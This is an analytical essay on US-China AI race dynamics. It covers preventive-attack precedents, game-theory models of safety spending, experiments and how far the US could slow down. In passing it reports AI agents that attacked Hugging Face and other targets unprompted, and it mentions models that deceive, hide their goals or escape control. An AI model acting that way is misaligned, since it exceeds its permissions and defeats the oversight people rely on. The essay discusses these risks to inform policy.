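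Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to avoid a strategic disadvantage, and that either country might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself. Threats could also backfire, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide and harden its data centres. That would make its intentions harder to judge and worsen the security dilemma. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney state their overall conclusion in the title of their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

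### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments faced a similar choice when a rival was close to building a nuclear bomb. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) finds that countries have attacked nuclear facilities in states without the bomb more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The count is strict, since it excludes an American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993, two years after the Gulf War.

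In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because Iran's facilities were scattered and it had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel did attack in June 2025, and American bombers joined later that month. By then Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other twice, in 2024, so they had begun to have the violent history that Fuhrmann and Kreps consider important. Their doubts that an attack would work also held up fairly well. The bombing badly damaged several sites, but afterwards international inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

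Fuhrmann's history and the strikes on Iran give 12 cases in which a government seriously considered attacking a state that had no nuclear weapons, counting each pair of countries once and leaving out wartime attacks. Five of the 12 (42%) led to an attack: Israel attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States attacked Iraq and Iran. The true rate is probably lower, because some governments must have considered an attack without leaving a public record.

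By contrast, none of the three attacks considered against nuclear-armed states went ahead. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, and Libya hoped to attack Israel in 1981. The one attempt on such a state that Fuhrmann describes came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles towards an Israeli reactor and missed. Three cases are too few to prove that nuclear weapons protect a programme. Even if the true rate of attack were 42%, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no attacks in three cases.

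The nearest precedent is from the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy seriously considered stopping China from getting the bomb. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using small nuclear weapons. They decided against an attack, partly because the military drawbacks seemed too great, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States held back when China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is a reason to expect restraint now that China can.

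Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programs when they felt threatened enough. Their data covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so the finding is less relevant to AI competition between the United States and China, which both have them. They also found that a country is a more likely target if it has an authoritarian government and a history of violent conflict with the attacker. China has both from an American point of view. But the United States is ahead in AI, so China has the stronger motive for sabotage, and its target would be a democracy. In Fuhrmann's data, no democracy without nuclear weapons was attacked in this way.

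The analogy has other weaknesses. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel struck, whereas AI developers have many. A reactor takes years to replace, but a company can often move its work to another data centre. Leaders also knew what a nuclear bomb could do, while today's leaders disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. Civilian ownership would offer AI projects little protection, though, since the Iraqi reactor was officially civilian and under international inspection.

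The Iraqi case also shows how an attack can backfire. The 1981 raid destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more determined weapons programme, which was close to producing a bomb when the 1991 war interrupted it. An attack on Chinese data centres might similarly persuade Beijing to start a state-led race to superintelligence, which it does not seem to have done yet.

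Covert sabotage has no usable base rate, because the most successful operations may never become public. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It became public in 2010 only because it spread beyond its target. Sabotage of an AI project could be even harder to detect, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons.

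Open attacks are easier to estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that either government will seriously consider one in peacetime within five years. Applying Laplace's rule to the three nuclear-armed targets gives a 20% chance of going ahead, or 1% overall. If the chance of war is 8% and half of such wars would include attacks on data centres, that adds another 4%, for a total of 5%. Most of the risk of an open attack on AI projects would then come from a war over something else, probably Taiwan. The chance of either a war or an open attack is about 9%, because adding the 8% for war to the 5% for attacks would count the 4% twice.

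## Does a closer race make developers spend less on safety?

In most formal models, a closer race makes developers spend less on safety, because a developer with a rival close behind gains more by skipping safety work. How much it skips depends on how much that work slows it down, how badly the rival wants to avoid losing, and whether the rival would also slow down if the leader did. The limited experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks after seeing a rival take one, and perhaps when they are falling behind. The leading American developer's closest rival is usually another American company.

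### The standard model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

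A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes that outcome. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

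*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. In the second case, the laggard could win by setting its safety just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would be about 0.2, the same as from losing (half of 0.4). These figures match Armstrong and his co-authors' formula. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the risks to 90% and 80%, so a closer race is more dangerous in this model.

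The margin can also be expressed in months. One unit of capability is what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, so if complete safety would delay the leader by 14 months, a seven-month lead is a margin of 0.5. The time the leader can spend on safety is its lead divided by the laggard's enmity, which is seven months if that enmity is 1 and the full 14 if it is 0.5. The leader's own enmity has no effect. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is therefore right in this model only if China thinks an American victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

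### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
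|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 out of a maximum of 2, and an enmity of 1. If the leader knows only its own capability, it thinks it will probably win, so it chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the risk is 5%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its margin is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. But if the other team's capability were 0.5, making both capabilities public would reduce the risk from 5% to zero, because the leader would see that it had a large lead. On average, public capabilities make the first two races in the table more dangerous and the third one safer.

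Risk is lowest when teams know nothing, because a team then expects little benefit from lowering safety. In the first row, lowering safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning by five percentage points. It would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

The harm from publicity depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

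1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the better team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6, and 99.8% if it is 30. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Public information is safer than private information unless *m* is high, and in the example that they plot, the switch comes at about 6. If *m* is extremely large, their model gives the same result for the leader as the one derived above.

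Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, whose own programme had lacked urgency, launched one less than four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and its rivals did not start a race in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't be used to test it.

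Secrecy looks much worse if developers can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each can hold back because it expects the other to do the same. If firms can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The teams in the older model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use information to respond when a rival stops holding back.

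American and Chinese developers fall between these cases because they can see each other's public models but not their internal ones. News that China is only weeks behind could make an American developer cut its testing if there is no agreement. The same openness would help both sides keep an agreement if they had one.

### Dangerous laggards

A tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn about a powerful technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The state that is behind may risk deploying a version it barely understands because it has little other hope of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

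The laggard gambles on safety only if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of success. A laggard that is very far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, waits, though the danger rises if it catches up. China's models are good enough to be useful, and if Chinese leaders came to see an American victory as intolerable, China would meet both conditions. At present, Beijing's behaviour looks more like that of a state willing to follow.

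Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time they deploy it. Below about 17%, both deploy it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

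Further safety improvements do reduce risk once both states are using the most powerful version. That happens sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to reduce risk between bitter rivals than between mild ones. The idea that safety improvements encourage riskier use seems most plausible for the military. Governments have so far avoided giving fully autonomous weapons the final decision, partly for fear of mistakes, and they might change their minds if reliability improved modestly. The idea is less relevant to a company that will release its best model anyway.

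### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

A disaster that would hurt everyone ought to make everyone careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect at all once a race is under way. Suppose that deploying an AI now has a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every player 100, and that the first player to deploy safely gains 10. Going first is then worth

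0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

If the rival goes first, the player faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, for an expected value of −20. The player therefore prefers to go first, although both players would be better off if neither deployed. If the harm from the disaster is raised to 1,000, going first is worth −192 and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Going first is still better by 8, because the disaster harms the player equally whoever causes it.

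This argument assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might wait too, and that each player gets 0 if both wait. If a disaster means a loss of 100, waiting is better when the chance that the rival waits is above 40%, but if it means a loss of 1,000, a chance of just over 4% is enough. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal unless the player is almost certain that its rival will deploy.

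This explains much of the disagreement among recent models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm responds to the other. They find that restraint is the only stable pattern of the kind they study when the risk of disaster is high, that firms race when it is low, and that either can happen in between. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint. They wrote about profit-seeking firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be far worse than losing, so a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. Even so, racing is most likely in that model when the two states are almost level.

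*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company in third place could release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that developers take fewer precautions if the loser's choices also affect the danger, because one developer's precautions reduce the danger less when its rival is careless. With maximum enmity, no information about capabilities and equal weight on both developers' precautions, the safety level they choose can fall by half.

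### What if safety costs little?

All these races are dangerous because precautions slow developers down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma that pushes safety to the lowest workable level, but only if making AI safe slows the growth of its capabilities. A reader discussing *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong suggested that developers might need some safety just to make their AI effective in the real world.

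It is easy to add this to the two-team model. Let *k* be the capability that a team gives up for complete safety, which the original model sets at 1. The same reasoning then gives

leader's safety = Δ / (*k* × *e*), up to 1.

With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80% if *k* is 1, 50% if it is 0.4, and zero if it is 0.2 or less. A close race therefore adds no risk of disaster if safety requires a small enough sacrifice.

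The cost varies with the kind of safety work. Customers will pay for a coding agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so competition may even encourage developers to work on reliability. Scott Alexander's 1–2% estimate for the cost of safety rules also implies a small *k*. Spending six months checking whether a model is hiding its real goals is much more expensive, and customers may never notice the benefit. A forecaster should expect competition to reduce long tests and pauses much more than ordinary reliability work.

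Governments may race recklessly even though an AI that nobody can control seems useless as a weapon. A system might work well for months before it fails, and governments do accept dangerous technology that is useful. Stafford and colleagues mention that accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rushed from biplanes to jets. The model partly accounts for the caution that an uncontrollable AI should encourage, because a winner that causes a disaster gets nothing. They find that their main results still hold when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it.

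### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They argue that these same assumptions imply a race would create three serious dangers.

The more decisive the advantage from winning an AI race, the greater three dangers become. The first is war, because China might attack rather than be left defenceless. The second is loss of control, because a state that thinks second place means defeat will be tempted to skip precautions, and an AI powerful enough to overcome a rival's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped. The third is harm to liberal democracy at home, since whoever controlled such an AI could have more power than courts, voters or legislatures could check.

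The argument is persuasive against the view that racing towards superintelligence is the safe choice because superintelligence would decide everything. It is less relevant to people who want a lead for ordinary economic or military reasons. If AI gives only a modest advantage, there is less reason to race, but a race is also less likely to start a war.

Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement that each side can verify, rather than the United States stopping alone. If the United States stopped and China continued, China might build superintelligence first, and the dangers of war and lost control would remain. *The Manhattan Trap* argues in its summary that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked under these conditions before. It is doubtful that these conditions hold today,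 because the companies that might build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they use the same kinds of chips for both. A separate government project would be easier to define in a treaty, but inspectors might still struggle to find a small one.

Leaders may also judge the risks differently from their citizens. A president who would lose power if a rival pulled ahead might accept a chance of catastrophe that most voters would reject. Even if governments are rational, as the argument assumes, they can have the wrong priorities.

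### What people do in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas by analysing the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they tied.

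Winners who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all their earnings. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they chose it, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds would have a 20% chance of losing their earnings.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Players' results on a separate test of attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

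The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. There is weaker evidence that position also mattered. When both players had just played safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent had not, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking. The paper's title therefore makes the effect of falling behind sound more certain than it is.

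The experiment provides some evidence that one developer's shortcuts encourage another's. It doesn't show that competition makes people act less safely, because every player had a rival and the researchers never varied how strong the competition was. They also didn't assign players to be ahead or behind, so the players who fell behind may have differed in other ways. Finally, a player's setback didn't hurt the opponent, whereas an AI disaster might hurt everyone.

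Older experiments with contests study competition more directly. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take bigger risks when doing so improves their relative position, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. This is consistent with the idea that a developer who is behind could be dangerous, but the results vary with the contest's rules, and few of these experiments resemble a long technology race.

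Role-playing exercises are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. No comparison group played without a race, and the game's rules reflect its designers' beliefs about AI, so the exercise is better evidence of how a race could go wrong than of how often one would.

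Companies' own behaviour would be better evidence, but it is easy to misread. Tan cites safety researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority. Their complaints are evidence of pressure on safety work, but they don't show how much testing the companies cut, or whether the pressure came from China, American competitors or investors. A more informative study would compare how long the same company tested similar models before and after a rival's release. It would also have to account for better testing tools, because a company that halves its testing time may be using AI to run the same tests faster.

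### American rivals and Chinese ones

A country can have several competing developers, which affects how the models apply. Suppose that complete safety would delay the leading American company by ten months, that another American company is one month behind it, and that the best Chinese company is seven months behind. If enmity is 1 for both rivals, the leader's safety is 0.7 when it competes only with the Chinese company and 0.1 when it also competes with the American one. Even if the American rival minds losing much less than the Chinese one does, it limits the leader's safety more unless its enmity is less than a seventh as strong.

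Adding more companies makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and public information, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 42% risk of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even when they expect building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

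*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common limit on the computing power they put into making AI more capable, they take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they could set a common limit, they would choose one that extended the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories in the model raced at that speed. The 69 months and the 4% are therefore only as reliable as those inputs.

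Comparing one laboratory's restraint with a common rule is more useful than the exact numbers. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the danger remains. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a company that can credibly commit to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down in response. Both models imply that a pledge does more good if it changes what rivals do. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

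Washington could impose a common rule on American companies by law, but not on Chinese ones. In the example above, such a rule would remove the one-month constraint and leave only the seven-month one. The leader's safety could then rise from 0.1 to 0.7 without any agreement with Beijing. But fear of losing the lead to China makes such a rule harder to pass. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race can weaken regulation as well as companies' own safety practices. Fear of China could therefore make American AI less safe even if no Chinese company came close enough to force an American one to cut its testing.

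## How much could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

Ordinary safety rules would shorten the United States' lead by only a few days, and it could probably delay its AI progress by about four months without losing that lead, even if China did not slow down. With a delay of a year or more, it would keep its lead only if Chinese progress slowed too. Chinese progress probably would slow somewhat, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models, but nobody has measured by how much.

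### Amodei's premise

Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

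His warning about China applies to the second step. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his claim that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) As "unpaced" indicates, the claim assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at their old speed.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He decided it was time to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Other uses he suggests for the time include more testing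 and research into what happens inside models (Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

A slowdown of a year or two would use up the US lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, democracies acting alone could slow down by a year at most without losing their lead.

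### A small cost is not a slowdown

Many safety rules would barely slow anyone down. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that they would add 1–2% to training costs. He thinks METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo Research, a similar non-profit, spends $15 million, so he allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise that about tenfold, to 1%. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

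The drop in the US compute advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold shortens the US lead by about three days at the growth rate implied by IFP's figures.

The result depends heavily on the cost of the training run. If a run cost $1 billion, $25 million would be 2.5% of it, and the tenfold adjustment would raise this to 25%, or about a month of lead. The adjustment is a rough guess by people Alexander doesn't name. A percentage of training costs is also a poor measure of delay, since a month's wait for approval may set a company back a month however small the fee.

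Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. If each raised costs by 10%, together they would multiply costs by 2.6 and use up four and a half months of lead, which could decide a close race. But he points out that many opponents of safety rules support selling advanced chips to China. IFP thought such sales could shrink the American advantage in new compute from tenfold to 1.7-fold. If the advantage in total compute eventually shrank as much, the United States would lose about eight months of its lead.

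Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Security that stops dangerous AI from escaping also keeps Chinese spies out, and location checks would make chips harder to smuggle. The checks would offset the effect of all the rules in Alexander's estimate if they raised the American compute advantage by only 2%. His argument is convincing for the disclosure and testing rules that legislators were debating in 2025, but it doesn't cover rules meant to delay progress.

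### Why the lead is not a fixed stock of months

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and cuts its pace of progress by half. If China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after 14 months. By then American progress is seven months behind where it would have been, so the country has exchanged seven months of lead for seven months of delay. If China slows down as well, the same lead buys more:

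| China's pace while America runs at half speed | Months until the lead is gone | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 14 | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 | 14 months |
| Half | Never | No limit |

If America develops AI at a fraction *u* of its normal pace and China at a fraction *c* of its own, each month of lead allows (1 − *u*) / (*c* − *u*) months of delay. Amodei's premise is the case where *c* is 1. With America at half speed, China would have to slow to 79% of its normal pace for his extra year to be possible, and to 65% for two years.

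IFP estimates that China would be about 13 months behind if it didn't copy American models, which suggests that Chinese progress might slow if American progress stopped completely. Chinese developers could copy their way towards the American level but not beyond it, and with their own chips they would pass it only after about 13 months. China would therefore take about 13 months to close a seven-month gap, averaging about 54% of its normal pace.

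That is probably too optimistic for the United States, because Chinese companies also use American models as research tools, so they could move faster than their chips alone would allow. And if the compute ratio between labs is only 5 to 1, copying explains almost none of the present gap, so China would hardly slow. China would therefore need between seven and 13 months to catch up if the United States stopped advancing.

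### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what goes into AI research, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it or limiting how far they can automate it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of compute sets companies back less than it might seem.

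*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and auditors would check the figures. The paper's example company starts with 64% of its compute going to this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3.

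If every leading American lab made that cut and Chinese labs made none, IFP's 16-to-1 ratio would fall to 3.75 to 1, and the lead from chips would fall from 13 months to 6.2. If Chinese labs still recovered half the lead from chips through imitation, the United States would be about three months ahead, but if they still recovered 6.5 months, it would be slightly behind. The first case is more plausible because copying helps less as a follower gets closer, but the second is possible enough that a cap this tight would be risky.

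Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. This is longer than the 6.8 months the compute formula gives, probably because slower research also delays the AI systems that would have sped up later research. A year is longer than the American lead, so the cap would be safe only if China slowed too.

Restrictions on automated research could be much milder. Amodei proposed in his November essay that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A seven-month lead would survive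 either delay, even if China didn't slow at all. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumed that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement.

Postponing one step of AI development by six weeks can delay overall progress by much less. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". In Lifland's model, this delays two dangerous-capability milestones by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up its voluntary 14-day waiting period throughout, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks.

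### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other case, companies keep building at full speed but test each model longer before releasing it. The true frontier doesn't slow, and Chinese labs wait longer for new models to copy.

Suppose the best internal American models are nine months ahead of China's, and American companies start delaying each release by an extra six months. The internal lead would stay at nine months if Chinese labs gained nothing from American releases, and would grow to 15 months if their progress depended entirely on those releases. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady and perhaps widen.

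The public gap could look alarmingly small in the meantime. If Chinese labs kept their old pace, their best model might soon trail the best American public model by one month instead of seven, even though the internal lead hadn't changed. A forecaster who looked only at leaderboards would conclude that the policy had nearly eliminated the American lead.

Delays would also cost American companies revenue, which they use to buy chips. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs would not necessarily pick up the lost sales. A larger problem is that longer testing before release protects the public from misuse but does little about an AI that escapes control inside the company that built it. The incidents that worried Amodei happened before release, so delaying release improves safety mainly if companies also restrict what their unreleased models can do.

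### Can the compute advantage pay for a slowdown?

In his October analysis for Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is several years of compute, not a few months of research. He estimates that the leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese lab, so it could match the Chinese lab's research with 29% of its own compute. If it spent twice as much compute on research as the Chinese lab, it would still have 43% left for safety, security and customers. Its research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab's, according to the relationship between compute and speed that Parrack uses.

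His figures make the 15% cap look less dangerous than IFP's do. A 4.3-fold cut would leave the American lab with about 0.8 times as much research compute as its Chinese rival, and it would do research about 0.9 times as fast. At that rate its lead would shrink by little more than a month a year. The main assumption is that the Chinese lab can't copy the American one's results.

Parrack also doubts that rushing is the fastest way to make progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these setbacks. This is plausible, but one company's experience in one year isn't enough to show that slower development would usually lead to more progress.

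He considers three ways the compute argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States did not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated capabilities matter more than national totals. If the leading American company had a fifth of its country's compute, then at Parrack's national ratio of 9 to 1 it would have only 1.8 times as much as a Chinese project that used all of China's. It could then give up 44% of its research compute before the Chinese project overtook it in speed, compared with 71% today. But China has not pooled its chips, and CSIS expects a single frontier training run to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. The United States could also pool its own chips in response.

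Failing export controls are a more immediate danger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between enforcing the controls robustly and bargaining with China over them, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Washington is wary of stricter enforcement because China could cut off supplies of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. At IFP's growth rate, the US lead shrinks by 3.25 months each time the ratio of US to Chinese compute halves. The United States would lose those months whether or not it slowed down, but it would have much less lead left to lose if it had already given up four months by slowing down. Congress should therefore consider a speed limit and chip sales together.

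The remaining danger is losing the lead by accident. Suppose the lead is seven months, but American officials need three months to notice that China is catching up and companies need two months to return to full speed. If China kept its full pace while America stood still, the United States could safely give up only two months of its lead. A partial slowdown leaves more room for error, because at half speed the lead shrinks half as fast while officials work out what is happening.

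The United States could lose its lead and later regain it. If American labs kept their chips and could do research 1.9 times as fast as China's, they would make up a two-month deficit in a little over two months. The important question is whether China could do something irreversible before then.

### The case against slowing down

American officials can't see Chinese companies' unreleased models or rule out a secret state project, and an American slowdown would give such a project more time. Qian thinks the fear of hidden Chinese advantages is largely psychological. That is a fair criticism of many claims about China, but it doesn't prove that no secret project exists.

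Theft is a bigger worry. If China stole the best unreleased American model during a slowdown, American companies would be moving too slowly to regain their lead. Longer delays before release would also leave valuable models sitting on company servers for longer before successors existed. Parrack thinks the danger of theft is instead a reason to slow down, because a lead that spies can take overnight isn't worth much and companies, which are not on track to keep out a determined state, need time to secure their systems. A slowdown would help against theft if companies used the time to improve security, but otherwise it would make the problem worse.

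People who oppose a slowdown also believe that the harm from a Chinese lead could last for generations. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and exercise total control at home. Anthropic's *2028* makes the milder argument that whoever leads will shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Bauschard quotes Amodei's view that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. If Amodei is right about those risks, an American slowdown could shift the danger to China rather than eliminate it.

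Situational Awareness adds that every month of lead matters for safety, because developers are most likely to abandon caution in a tight race. So it matters when the United States uses its lead. Four months used up in 2027 won't be available in 2028, when the models might be far more dangerous and a pause more valuable. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, concluded more simply from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

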